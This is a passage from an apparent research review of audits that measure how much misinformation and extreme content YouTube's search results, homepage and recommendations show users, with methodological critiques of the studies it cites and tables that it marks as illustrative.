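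In both countries, results sorted by relevance or view count leaned toward opposing misinformation, while results sorted by upload date or rating leaned toward promoting it. Sorting by date or rating probably leaves out some of the quality signals in YouTube's default ranking. Overall, 31.55% of top-ten results promoted misinformation, but this figure weights all four sort orders equally, so someone who used the default order would probably have seen less.

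Search results for two topics, the claim that the virus was a biological weapon and the theory that it leaked from a laboratory, leaned toward misinformation under every sort order in both countries. Jung, Juneja and Mitra counted a video discussing a leak, which US intelligence agencies consider plausible, as misinformation only if it also made a claim that those agencies had rejected, such as that the virus was a weapon.

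### Information panels

Godinez and Mustafaraj (2024), in *YouTube and Conspiracy Theories*, tested how consistently YouTube shows its information panels in search. They asked 309 people in the United States what they would type to look up conspiracy theories, and collected 620 different phrases. On 16 dates between March and July 2023, they searched for all of the phrases at the same time from logged-out browsers in 14 American locations.

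Panels appeared on 16.63% of the 138,880 result pages, and only 114 of the phrases ever triggered one. Most were background panels linking to an encyclopedia, and the rest were fact-checks or, very rarely, news stories. Location made little difference to whether a panel appeared, and the date made slightly more. Between 101 and 108 phrases showed a panel in any one location on any one day. Panels appeared consistently for all but 22 of the 114 phrases, and for those 22 they were missing about half the time.

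Small changes in wording had a bigger effect. "Jfk assassination" brought up a panel from Encyclopaedia Britannica, while "who shot john f. kennedy?" and "government killed jfk" did not. A search for "deep state" brought up news panels on two days when the quotation marks were included, but never without them. Four of the ten subjects people mentioned most (9/11, COVID-19, vaccines and elections) had no background panel. When Godinez and Mustafaraj repeated the searches that autumn, YouTube had added one on 9/11, and 17 other panels had disappeared.

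Robertson and colleagues found that Google showed a low-quality warning banner for 301 queries in October 2023, and that 154 of those queries had lost it by the following March.

A missing panel doesn't necessarily leave anyone misinformed, since a search for "government killed jfk" might return ten good documentaries. Godinez and Mustafaraj recorded the panels but didn't label the videos, so their data can't show whether panels were missing where viewers most needed them. They also suggest that YouTube may sometimes leave a panel out to avoid introducing people to a theory. The panels that did appear were often mild, with only seven of the 31 background panels mentioning conspiracy theories and just one using the word "disproven".

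### Who chose the words

Every rate in these audits depends on which queries the researchers selected, and each selection method introduces a different bias. Jung, Juneja and Mitra took some of their queries from the tags on misinformation videos, which the makers chose so that people would find the videos. They then added a string of alternative names for COVID-19 to each query to keep the results on topic, which few real searchers would do. Godinez and Mustafaraj got phrases from ordinary people, but only because a survey had asked for them. The Swiss team used Google Trends to favor common wordings, which helps in choosing between two phrases but doesn't show how many people search for either.

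Nobody outside the platforms knows how often people use each kind of query, and the average depends heavily on it. The 22% of cancer results that Jamie and colleagues flagged on TikTok comes from an audit in which a third of the queries had alternative-medicine wording. The same rates can be reweighted with invented shares:

| Alternative medicine | Medical | Patients' stories | Average misinformation |
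|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of searches | 85% | 10% | about 9% |
| 20% of searches | 70% | 10% | about 16% |

Neither average would describe any one person well. Someone who always searches for natural cures would see far more misinformation than either figure suggests. The audit also left out people who don't yet know what they are looking for. Jamie and colleagues consider them the most important group, because whatever TikTok shows first could sway them most easily.

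### What YouTube's search API leaves out

Many researchers collect YouTube search results only through its Data API. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design*, tested the API by running 11 searches every week for six months in 2024, each time requesting videos from every day since mid-October 2023. For "Ukraine war", the API returned about 450 videos a day for the latest 20 days, about 130 a day for the 40 days before that, and about 20 or fewer for any earlier day. Most, and possibly all, of the missing videos were still on YouTube. A search for videos from the month before the June 2024 European Parliament election returned 8,354 on the day after the vote and 635 ten weeks later.

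Search results can keep changing even after their number settles. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, repeated identical searches about past events, including the Brexit referendum, every five days for 12 weeks. The number of videos returned stayed roughly constant, but the videos kept changing, and by the end some topics shared fewer than half their videos with the first collection. The smallest topic, the discovery of the Higgs boson, was by far the most stable.

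This problem is worst for studies that use the API to reconstruct what people published about a past event, for example to estimate what share of the videos about an epidemic were false. Such an estimate could be too high or too low. Rieder and colleagues found that popular videos were no more likely to stay in the results, whereas Efstratiou found that shorter and better-liked videos appeared more often. Neither study checked whether false videos disappear faster than accurate ones.

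These gaps should matter less for studies of what YouTube shows searchers at a given moment. The Swiss audit, the comparison with South Africa and the test of information panels all loaded YouTube's pages in a browser, so the gaps don't affect them directly. The audit of opioid myths by Jung, Mittal and colleagues took its search results from the API, however, and a person typing the same words on the site might have seen a different list.

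Researchers who have to use the API can find more of the relevant videos by searching within 20 days of an event and repeating the search. When Rieder and colleagues searched ten times in a row for videos about ChatGPT from a single day, they found 773 in total, up from 456 on the first search.

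## Audits run on real people's accounts

Most bot experiments and query audits use new accounts. An account that someone has used for years may have thousands of videos about music, football and home repairs in its watch history, with a few conspiracy videos among them. To find out what YouTube recommends to such accounts, researchers ask volunteers to lend them theirs.

Volunteers install a browser extension that records what YouTube shows them while they are logged in. Everyone then follows the same steps, such as running the same searches or always clicking the top recommendation. Since people don't choose what to click, differences in what YouTube shows them should come from their accounts.

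Some extensions also load the same pages in an incognito window, where the person is logged out and the browser sends none of their usual cookies. The two windows share a computer, a location and a moment in time, so a comparison between them should isolate personalization. It can be measured as the share of videos that the two lists don't have in common:

$$\text{personalization} = 1 - \frac{\text{videos in both lists}}{\text{videos in either list}}$$

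If a person's account and an incognito window each show ten videos, with eight in common, the two lists contain 12 different videos, so the personalization score is 1 - 8/12, or 0.33. Some of that difference is due to chance. Identical bots in Srba and colleagues' trial run shared about 70% of their recommendations, which would give a score of roughly 0.46 with no personalization. Comparing the first incognito window with a second one would show how much of the difference is noise.

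### An audit of election-fraud claims

Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra used an extension of this kind in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, an audit of whether YouTube was enforcing its rules against false claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. They ran the audit about two years after the vote. Through Twitter and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they recruited 99 Americans who had used YouTube for news about the election. There were 39 Democrats, 34 independents and 26 Republicans, and about 22% of the participants agreed that the election had been stolen from Donald Trump.

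The 88 search queries came from Google Trends and from the tags on videos that people promoting the fraud claims had shared on Twitter. The 45 seed videos were the most viewed ones the researchers could find, 15 for each stance. Every day for nine days, the extension did the following in both windows:

1. It saved the homepage.
2. It opened a seed video, watched it for two minutes, and followed the up-next video five times in a row. It did this for five seed videos a day.
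3. It saved the homepage again and ran all 88 searches.

The seed videos promoted the fraud claims on the first three days, were neutral on the next three and debunked the claims on the last three. Before each change of stance, the extension deleted the history it had created. Everyone got the three stances in the same order, so if YouTube's recommendations changed during those nine days for some other reason, the change would look like an effect of the seed videos.

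Search results were almost the same in the two windows, for members of every party. They also leaned against the fraud claims, with a negative average misinformation score for 84 of the 88 queries. The exceptions were "stop the steal", "voting machine fraud", "ballots in garbage" and "ballots thrown out". The searches returned 4,901 different videos in the top ten results. Of these, 959 debunked the claims, 865 were neutral and 103 promoted them. The 103 were about 2% of all the videos, or 5% of those about the election.

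Searches containing the word "fraud" returned videos that opposed the claims of election fraud more strongly than searches like "presidential election 2020" did. Juneja and her colleagues conclude that YouTube gave more attention to searches about fraud. The wording of the searches may explain the difference just as well. News reports that debunk the claims have "fraud" in their titles, while a search for the election brings up debates and vote counts, which score zero. "Stop the steal" was the slogan of the people making the claims, so it would be more likely to bring up their own videos.

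The up-next trails differed a lot between the two windows, though less when the seed video debunked the claims. The researchers call the trails highly personalized. Some of the difference probably comes from following a chain, because if the first up-next video differs, the other four follow from a different starting point. Subscriptions played a fairly small part. For half the participants, no more than 10% of the trail videos came from channels they subscribed to.

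Yet the two windows had practically the same misinformation scores (p = 0.53). A person's history affected which videos came up next but not, on average, how much those videos supported the fraud claims.

### Where the trails led

The researchers' figures don't support their further claim that the trails show a filter bubble. They based it on the trails that started from promoting videos, which scored well above zero. But they scored each trail with SERP-MS, which gives the first of five videos a third of the weight, and they seem to have counted the seed video as the first. A promoting seed followed by four neutral videos would score 0.33, and the trails from promoting seeds scored between 0.28 and 0.33.

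A better test leaves out the seed and measures how often a step in the trail led to a promoting or a debunking video. The paper gives the share of each kind of step, such as from a neutral video to a promoting one, and the last two columns below are sums of these shares. Each range spans the values for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

| Seed videos | Trail score | Steps leading to a promoting video | Steps leading to a debunking video |
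|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting | 0.28 to 0.33 | 1.8% to 4.2% | 5.5% to 8.5% |
| Neutral | -0.02 to 0.01 | 3.3% to 5.1% | 3.6% to 5.8% |
| Debunking | -0.51 to -0.49 | 0.9% to 1.0% | 22.8% to 25.9% |

Trails that started from videos promoting misinformation led to debunking videos more often than to other promoting videos. In all three political groups, they also led to promoting videos slightly less often than trails that started from neutral videos did. Someone who started from a promoting video and let five more play would have seen another promoting video in about one of every five to eleven trails.

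The trails from debunking seeds do look like a bubble. About half the time, a debunking video was followed by another. Much of this came from YouTube recommending more videos from the same channel. The debunking seeds included clips from late-night comedy shows such as *Last Week Tonight*, and trails that included that channel had four of its videos on average.

These small percentages depend on a classifier that mislabeled about 9% of videos in testing. It labeled only 431 of the roughly 47,000 videos as promoting misinformation, so a modest number of mistakes could change the shares of such videos considerably.

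Homepages hardly changed. The researchers scored the top ten videos before and after each day's trails, and the average change was at most 0.06 on a scale from -1 to 1. The direction of the changes is unclear because the paper's formula and its explanation of the result have opposite signs. Five seed videos a day that promote misinformation add little to a history built up over years. Off-topic videos also keep a homepage's score close to zero.

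The audit's timing also favored YouTube. In December 2020, YouTube began removing videos that alleged widespread election fraud, so the seed videos promoting that claim were ones it had left up for almost two years. It stopped enforcing the rule in June 2023, and nobody has repeated the audit since.

### Recommendations during the election itself

Bisbee, Brown and colleagues collected the data for *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (2022) from October 29 to December 8, 2020, before the removals. They recruited 361 Americans through Facebook ads. Each person logged in to YouTube, opened a randomly assigned video on politics, sport or another topic, and then clicked through 20 videos by a fixed rule, such as always taking the second recommendation. A browser extension recorded about 410 recommendations per person. Afterward, participants rated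 their concern about fraudulent ballots from 0 to 100.

The least concerned participants got about four recommendations about election fraud, and the most concerned got about twelve. In their regressions, the researchers compared people with the same starting video and clicking rule, so neither explains the gap. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when they also accounted for age, education and party.

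Although the gap was threefold, twelve videos are only 3% of the recommendations, and most of them may not have been about fraud. The researchers identified the topic with software that groups videos by the words in their titles, descriptions and tags. That topic was mostly general Trump news, and its most typical videos included White House press briefings from September 2020. Of the 1,312 videos in the topic that people labeled by hand, 82 endorsed the fraud claims, 84 reported them neutrally, 123 refuted them, and the other 1,023 weren't about fraud.

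At that rate, twelve recommendations would include fewer than one video endorsing the claims. The rate was probably higher for the participants most worried about fraudulent ballots, since the share of endorsing videos rose with that concern. Even the most worried tenth got more videos refuting the claims than endorsing them.

The participants answered the survey after clicking through the videos, so the recommendations could have caused their concern about fraud. Bisbee and colleagues think this unlikely, because people spent little time on any video and the researchers found no link between time spent and fraud content. The sample was young, well educated and mostly Democratic, so the researchers regard their result as a lower bound. That is reasonable but can't be checked without a sample that includes more Trump voters.

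### What changes when people choose

The same research group used the method to study political slant. *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,639 American users who took part in fall 2020. Some had to follow a fixed clicking rule, and others clicked whichever recommendation interested them most.

When participants could choose what to click, YouTube recommended somewhat more conservative videos to Republicans than to other people. The difference disappeared when participants followed fixed rules for clicking. In both groups, the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations, and of the earlier videos, only the last two watched mattered much. This fits YouTube's description of the current video as its main signal, and the bot experiments in which one recent video had more influence than a long watch history.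 Everyone's recommendations drifted toward moderately conservative videos and became narrower, regardless of their politics.

An earlier version of the study, which members of the team summarize in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, covered 527 people, all following fixed rules. It found a small but statistically significant difference between what the algorithm recommended to liberals and to conservatives. The later version has more people and compares Republicans with everyone else, which may be why the difference went away.

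The earlier version also looked at each person separately and found a small group that an average over everyone would not show. Fourteen of the 527 people, about 3%, ended up with recommendations that were both narrow in range and more extreme than 95% of all the recommendations in the study.

The 2026 study could find no gap under fixed rules while the election study found one because the two measure different things. Eight extra videos about Trump and the election among 410 would barely change the average slant of someone's recommendations. An algorithm can be close to neutral between the parties overall and still recommend slightly more videos about one rumor to the people inclined to believe it.

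### A German data donation

The largest of these audits took place in Germany before the 2021 federal election. DataSkop, a project that lets people donate data about what platforms show them, collected donations from July 15 to August 25. About 5,000 people took part, and 2,600 to 4,400 of them had usable data, depending on the step. *The Tree of Complexity*, a policy paper from the Berlin think tank interface, compares YouTube's playlist of top news stories, its search results for seven queries, and its up-next recommendations.

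The audit counts how many videos came from "authoritative" channels, meaning the public broadcasters and every channel that appeared in the news playlist. It doesn't label videos as true or false.

| Part of YouTube | Videos from authoritative channels | Influence of the user's subscriptions and history |
|---|---|---|
| News playlist (first 5) | 100%, by definition | Hardly any |
| Search results (first 10) | 74% | Little |
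| Up next, logged out (first 10) | 68% | Hardly any |
| Up next, logged in (first 10) | 32% | About half the videos came from channels the user followed or had watched |

In DataSkop's data, logging in cut the authoritative share of up-next recommendations by more than half. This is better evidence of personalization than the American trails, because DataSkop recorded ten recommendations beside the same video for every participant. But it is weak evidence about misinformation, because a cooking video from a channel the user follows also counts as not authoritative.

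The search average also hides large differences between queries. For "Scholz", the name of the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor, 98% of the results came from authoritative channels. For a query asking whom to vote for in the election, only about 16% did, because one independent journalist's channel dominated the results. YouTube had supported that journalist through a program of grants and training, so the low share is little cause for concern. A high share doesn't guarantee variety, though. The German news channel Welt supplied more than half of the first five videos in the news playlist, a dominance Kayser-Bril also reported in *YouTube cleaned its ‘news’ section… with content from Axel Springer*.

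The search comparison is also weak. DataSkop ran the logged-out searches in the same browser session, with cookies still active, and left less than a minute between queries. The logged-out results may therefore have looked like the logged-in ones partly because YouTube could still recognize the browser. Using an incognito window avoids most of this problem.

The result most relevant to misinformation comes from one seed video, since removed by YouTube, which claimed that there were first signs of long-term harm from mRNA vaccines. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* had found that two channels with some fringe content made up roughly 3% of the recommendations beside this video, and concluded that few users would be misled. Researchers at interface counted users instead. They listed 25 recommended videos about natural healing, esotericism or vaccine skepticism, and found that 273 of 3,506 people,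 about 8%, had at least three of them among their top ten recommendations. These people's news playlists and search results looked no different from anyone else's, so an audit of search alone would have missed them.

### How real accounts compare with bots

Watch history barely changed search results in audits of both bots and real accounts. Each bot had watched forty conspiracy videos, while the volunteers had years of ordinary viewing.

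The audits seem to disagree about related videos. In 2021, 43% of the recommendations beside 9/11 videos promoted misinformation once a bot had watched 40 conspiracy films. In the American election audit, only 2% to 4% of the steps from seed videos that promoted misinformation led to a video that also promoted it. Much of this gap comes from differences unrelated to the accounts. The subjects differ, YouTube had already removed many of the election videos, and a five-step walk drifts off its subject in a way that a list beside the seed video doesn't. The 2020 pseudoscience audit, which also used five-step walks, is a closer match to the election audit, and it found a share of only 3.6% even for the bot with a pseudoscience history.

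The rest of the gap probably comes from the watch histories, since few real accounts contain only conspiracy films. Bot audits therefore overestimate how much misinformation YouTube recommends to a typical user. They may still approximate what it recommends to the small group who watch such videos for hours a day, and these people are the hardest to recruit as volunteers.

People have to agree to let researchers record their recommendations, and those who most distrust universities and the press are probably the least willing. The American audits also required a desktop browser, which excluded people who watch only on a phone or television. Small samples make this worse. If 3% of users get many extreme recommendations, a sample of 99 will include about three of them, too few to distinguish from chance.

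None of these audits shows how much misinformation is on real people's homepages, although the homepage reacted most strongly to history in the bot experiments. The American election audit reports only how much homepages changed over a day, and the other studies measured search results, the news playlist or recommendations beside videos.

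## Browsing records of what people watch and how they reached it

In most of these audits, volunteers clicked where the researchers told them to. To find out what people choose to watch on their own, researchers use browsing panels, whose members let software log the web pages they open. Each YouTube video has its own address, so the log lists the videos a person watched and the page they had open just before each one, called the referrer. If the referrer was a YouTube search, researchers count the view as coming from search. If it was another video, they usually assume the person clicked on a related video or let autoplay run.

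Browsing records usually don't show what else was on the page, so researchers can't tell what a person saw and passed over. The referrer can also be wrong if someone has several tabs open. Panel members can pause the software, sometimes without leaving a trace. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) used a year of viewing records from the polling company YouGov. It excluded everyone with fewer than 50 videos because the records didn't show when people had switched the tracking off.

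### Where views of political channels began

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, studied 21.4 million video views by 309,813 Americans who used YouTube on a desktop computer between 2016 and 2019. The data came from a panel run by the market research company Nielsen. The researchers sorted 974 political channels that earlier studies had classified into six groups, and gave every video the label of its channel. The far-right group included white supremacist channels and channels promoting QAnon. The "anti-woke" group contained channels defined mainly by their opposition to progressive social justice movements.

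The table shows which page people had open just before a video from four of the groups.

| Page before the video | Far right | Anti-woke | Left | Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Search, on YouTube or elsewhere | 6.4% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| A channel's page | 6.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
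| Outside website | 41.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 40.2% |

Search brought in the smallest share of far-right views, less than half its share for centrist channels. Outside websites brought in the most. Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress that people were about twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere else as from a previous video. But those other places include the homepage, which YouTube fills largely with recommendations. Adding the homepage to related videos raises the share of far-right views that recommendations could explain from 36% to 44%. For the left and anti-woke channels, the combined share is 51%.

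Even 44% may be too low. If a video started automatically in a background tab and the person switched to it from a news site, the log would record the news site as the source. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore treat the outside share as an upper bound and the related-video share as a lower bound.

They also checked whether far-right videos became more common as people kept watching, as one would expect if recommendations were steering viewers there. In long sessions, far-right videos were instead slightly more common near the start, and 80% of all sessions consisted of a single video. People in the far-right group were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. These findings fit the explanation that people were already interested in far-right material, although a check within sessions would miss a change that took months.

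### Subscribers and rabbit holes

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) draws on far fewer people but more detailed records of what they saw. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that logged their browsing and saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including its recommendations and whether the person subscribed to the channel. The researchers listed 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as marginalized. Most of the channels on both lists are on the political right.

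About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for the same share of time on extremist channels.

People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel made 92.9% of the views of alternative videos. The equivalent figures were 84.7% for extremist videos and 62% for mainstream news channels. Outside websites led to 52.4% of alternative views and 46.6% of extremist ones, compared with about 41% for ordinary videos, a smaller difference than the paper's title suggests. For extremist videos, part of the difference came from sites such as Gab and 4chan, which preceded 9.3% of views.

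Subscribers can open a channel's videos from several places, such as the channel's page, the homepage or the list beside another video, so these shares can't be added to the shares for search or related videos. According to Beaupré, the YouTube director whose interview PPC Land covered in September 2026, people most often reach videos from their subscribed channels through the list beside another video. Some of the views that Chen and colleagues attribute to loyal subscribers therefore also came from recommendations.

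Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", in which YouTube leads people to more extreme channels than they were looking for. They started with every view of an alternative or extremist video that came from a recommendation, then added conditions one by one.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to such a video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
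| Came from a less extreme kind of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row is the figure people quote, and it uses a strict definition. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018 and subscribed would not be counted, however many recommendations they followed in 2020. Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound for reasons like this. Recommendations did offer more of the same to people already watching, with 47.9% of the recommendations beside alternative videos leading to other alternative videos.

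In a fact sheet, YouTube limits its 0.5% goal for borderline content to "non-subscribed" recommendations. If the audience for borderline videos resembles the audience for alternative channels in these results, the goal leaves out most of the people who watch them. YouTube has also changed its description of where borderline views come from. Chen and colleagues quote it as saying that most come from "other platforms that link to YouTube", but YouTube now says they come from sources other than non-subscribed recommendations. That is a much weaker claim, because those sources include YouTube's own search results and recommendations to subscribers.

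### How far this applies to misinformation

Neither team checked whether any video was true. They labeled channels by their politics, which is only a partial guide to accuracy. Joe Rogan's show accounted for 21.8% of the time people spent on alternative channels, and many of its episodes have nothing to do with politics or conspiracy theories. A wellness channel that promotes juice as a cancer cure would not have been on any of the lists.

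The findings probably apply best to political conspiracy theories such as QAnon, whose channels were part of the far-right group. People who believe them are likely to behave like the far-right audience, subscribing to a few channels and following links from like-minded sites. Search probably plays a larger part in health misinformation, because someone with a new symptom has a question but no favorite channel. Even within politics, the share of views that came from search varied by a factor of two between groups.

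### Separating the person from the algorithm

A browsing log can't show whether someone watched far-right videos because they wanted to or because YouTube kept offering them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two by having bots imitate real people. From Nielsen records for October 2021 to December 2022, they chose 125 viewing histories, 93 with a lot of far-right news and 32 that were almost entirely centrist. They used four logged-in bots for each:

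1. All four bots watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each.
2. One bot continued with the next 60 videos the person had watched.
3. The other three stopped copying and followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the up-next video, one picked at random from the top 30 related videos, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

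The researchers scored each video's partisanship based on its channel. They treated the gap between the copying bot and a rule-following bot as the effect of the person's own preferences. The bots that followed recommendations generally watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. The results were similar when the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers also subscribed to each person's three most-watched channels.

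The people who watched the most far-right content watched more of it than YouTube would have given them if they had just accepted its recommendations. This is good evidence against the idea that the system leads passive viewers to extreme content. It is weaker evidence of what would happen without recommendations, a comparison that Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe as missing. The copying bot repeated what a real person had watched, and that person had probably found some of those videos through recommendations. Someone who always picks the most extreme video from a list of 20 is relying on both the list and their own taste, and none of the rule-following bots behaves like that.

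Hosseinmardi and colleagues also rank the homepage as the most moderate surface, followed by the up-next video and then the other related videos. The ranking is shaky because it compares the constant terms of three regressions. As the equation is written, those terms describe a person who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first 60, and the experiment included no such person.

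A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from the history of a far-right viewer, then switched to the history of a centrist one. Far-right videos had practically disappeared from the related videos after 30 to 40 centrist ones, regardless of how many videos the bot had watched before the switch. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations remained after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with the longer history. This matches YouTube's statement that the homepage depends more on watch history than its other surfaces do.

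The 2021 replication seemed to find a faster recovery, with homepage scores improving right after one debunking video. The two results are compatible, because the score can improve when debunking videos appear even if some conspiracy videos remain.

The bot experiments have some limitations. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the main analysis left out the 20% of videos that had no partisanship score. The experiments also date from early 2023, so they can't show how YouTube worked before its 2019 changes.

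### What Google shows and what people click

None of the panel studies here covers how people choose among search results on YouTube, and the closest evidence is about Google. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to save the results pages people saw around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They compared these pages with the results people clicked and with the rest of their browsing. In 2020 they had 227,659 results pages from 459 people.

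A news site counted as unreliable if it appeared on a list from earlier research or failed to meet the standards of NewsGuard, an organization whose journalists rate news sites.

| Measure of unreliable news | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pages showing at least one unreliable site | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Share among the results people clicked | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Share across all their browsing | 3.03% | 1.86% |

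The size of the gaps is uncertain because the first row counts whole pages of results and the others count visits. The differences between groups are easier to interpret. Strong Republicans clicked on unreliable sites more often than strong Democrats did, but Google did not show them more of these sites. In 2020, about 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the clicks on unreliable news, while 25% accounted for 90% of the times it appeared.

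Differences in what people typed explained much of the small difference in what they saw. An audit that sends the same query from every account removes the differences in queries, and it also can't show who clicks on the one unreliable result in ten. Two people could therefore get identical results in an audit but read very different things in their real searches. The reliability label applies to whole sites, so an accurate article on an unreliable site is counted as unreliable, and a false article on a reputable site is not.

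### The 70% figure and what replaced it

The often-repeated figure that recommendations drive 70% of YouTube watch time comes from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who spoke on a panel at the CES technology fair in January 2018. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018) and Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations drive 70% of what we watch* both give this number, while CBS News' *CES*, on the same talk, gives "more than 75 percent". None of the three reports explains how YouTube calculated the figure. Researchers still cite it as current, for example in *EmoTrack* (2026), a paper on an app that helps people reflect on their online habits.

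YouTube has not published an updated percentage, and Beaupré gave no traffic shares in the September 2026 interview. European law now requires YouTube to publish a yearly assessment of its risks. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found that the 2025 assessment describes safeguards in the recommendation system and gives the overall share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, but provides no data on whether the safeguards work.

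The closest replacement comes from Metricool, a company that sells social media software. EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential* reports Metricool's 2026 figures, in which 61% of views came from the Shorts feed, 11% from subscribers, 9% from search and 3% from channel pages. These are shares of views, so a Short that someone swipes away counts as much as an hour-long documentary, and the accounts Metricool tracks may not be typical. Still, the figures suggest that most YouTube views now come from the Shorts feed, which did not exist in 2018 and which hardly any of the audits tested.

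The share of views that come from recommendations, even if measured accurately, would overstate the share that recommendations cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Counting clicks attributes the visit to the recommendation, but the person might have searched for a hat anyway.

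There is one direct measurement of how much viewing a YouTube feature added. When YouTube launched autoplay in 2015, it increased total watch time by 4% and desktop watch time by 8%, according to internal documents that came out in US lawsuits and that Chapman and Steinberg describe. Autoplay's share of watch time roughly doubled at night. The 4% is only what autoplay added to a site that already had recommendations, so it doesn't show how much viewing recommendations cause altogether.

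The panels described here also miss most viewing, because they logged only browsing on computers. By the end of 2025, 35% of YouTube viewing time was on television sets and 31% on mobile devices, according to figures from the research agency Digital i in Sharecast News (2026). People watching on a television can't easily follow a link from a news site, so outside websites probably matter less there, and the homepage and autoplay more.

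### An illustration with 100 views

Suppose a person watches 100 videos on YouTube, 10 of them from search results, 45 from the homepage and 45 from related videos. This split is invented, though 10% is close to Metricool's figure for search. Multiplying the views from each surface by that surface's rate of misinformation gives the person's exposure. Papadamou and colleagues measured the rates below in December 2020, for an account with a history of watching pseudoscience and for a logged-out browser.

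| Surface | Views | Rate with pseudoscience history | Pseudoscience views | Rate logged out | Pseudoscience views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 10 | 10.9% | 1.1 | 9.8% | 1.0 |
| Homepage | 45 | 9.8% | 4.4 | 1.9% | 0.9 |
| Related videos | 45 | 3.6% | 1.6 | 1.2% | 0.5 |

For the person with the pseudoscience history, search provides the fewest pseudoscience views despite its higher rate, and the homepage provides four times as many. For the logged-out person, search and the homepage provide nearly equal numbers.

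Those search figures assume that every search is on one of the audit's topics. If only one search in ten is on those topics and the rest return no pseudoscience, views from search fall to about 0.1 for each person. For search to match the homepage again, the logged-out person would need about nine in ten searches to be on these topics, and the person with the pseudoscience history would need about 40 such searches for every 45 videos opened from the homepage.

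The related-video figures need a similar correction, because the audit's walks all started from a video found through one of those searches. If only one in ten related-video views follows such a start, and the others lead to no pseudoscience, the 1.6 falls to about 0.2 and the 0.5 to about 0.05. The homepage rate doesn't need this correction.

The order of the three surfaces also depends on the invented split of views among them. Of the far-right views in the 2016 to 2019 panel that came from one of these surfaces, about 72% came from another video, 16% from the homepage and 13% from search. With those shares and the uncorrected rates, for every 100 views, the person with the pseudoscience history would get 2.6 pseudoscience views from related videos, 1.5 from the homepage and 1.4 from search. The logged-out person would get the most from search, at 1.2.

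All of these figures are based on the assumption that people click at random on what YouTube shows them. If the person with the pseudoscience history were twice as likely to open a pseudoscience video as any other video, the homepage figure in the table would rise from 4.4 views to about 8.

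## Experiments on whether the surface changes what people believe

The illustration with 100 views counts every pseudoscience video equally, whether people found it by searching or on the homepage. But a false video may be more persuasive on one surface than on another. If a video found by searching changed twice as many minds as the same video on a homepage, search would matter more than its share of views suggests.

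Search results could change what people believe. People who search have chosen the subject and usually want an answer, so they are likely to pay attention and may act on what they find. They may also take a high ranking as a sign of quality. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people often trusted the majority view in their search results.

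Feeds could change beliefs because a homepage can show a false claim to people who have never wondered about the subject, and can show it again the next day. Psychologists have often found that people are more likely to think a statement is true if they have seen it before. But people give most items in a feed little attention. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) showed 585 people mock-ups of a Reddit feed with the same post at different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people engaged with it by about 40%, but people found it just as trustworthy. The result on trust may not carry over to search, where people have more reason to think that the order reflects quality.

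### Looking up a false story on Google

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested the common advice to look up a doubtful story online. They showed people news articles, many of which professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading, and asked some of them to search online before judging whether each article was true. The articles included some on COVID-19 vaccines and the Trump impeachment, according to CSMaP's *Evaluating the Truthfulness of Fake News Through Online Searches*. The table gives the results for false or misleading articles, as reported in Nieman Lab's *Asking people to “do the research” on fake news stories* (2024).

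| Study | People | Articles | Effect of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,006 | Up to 48 hours old | 19% more likely to rate the article true |
| 2 | 4,252 | Newly published, rated before and after searching | 17.6% of those who had judged it correctly switched to "true" |
| 3 | 4,042 | Three to six months old, rated before and after | 18% more people rated it true |
| 4 | 1,130 | New, on COVID-19 | 20% more likely to rate it true |
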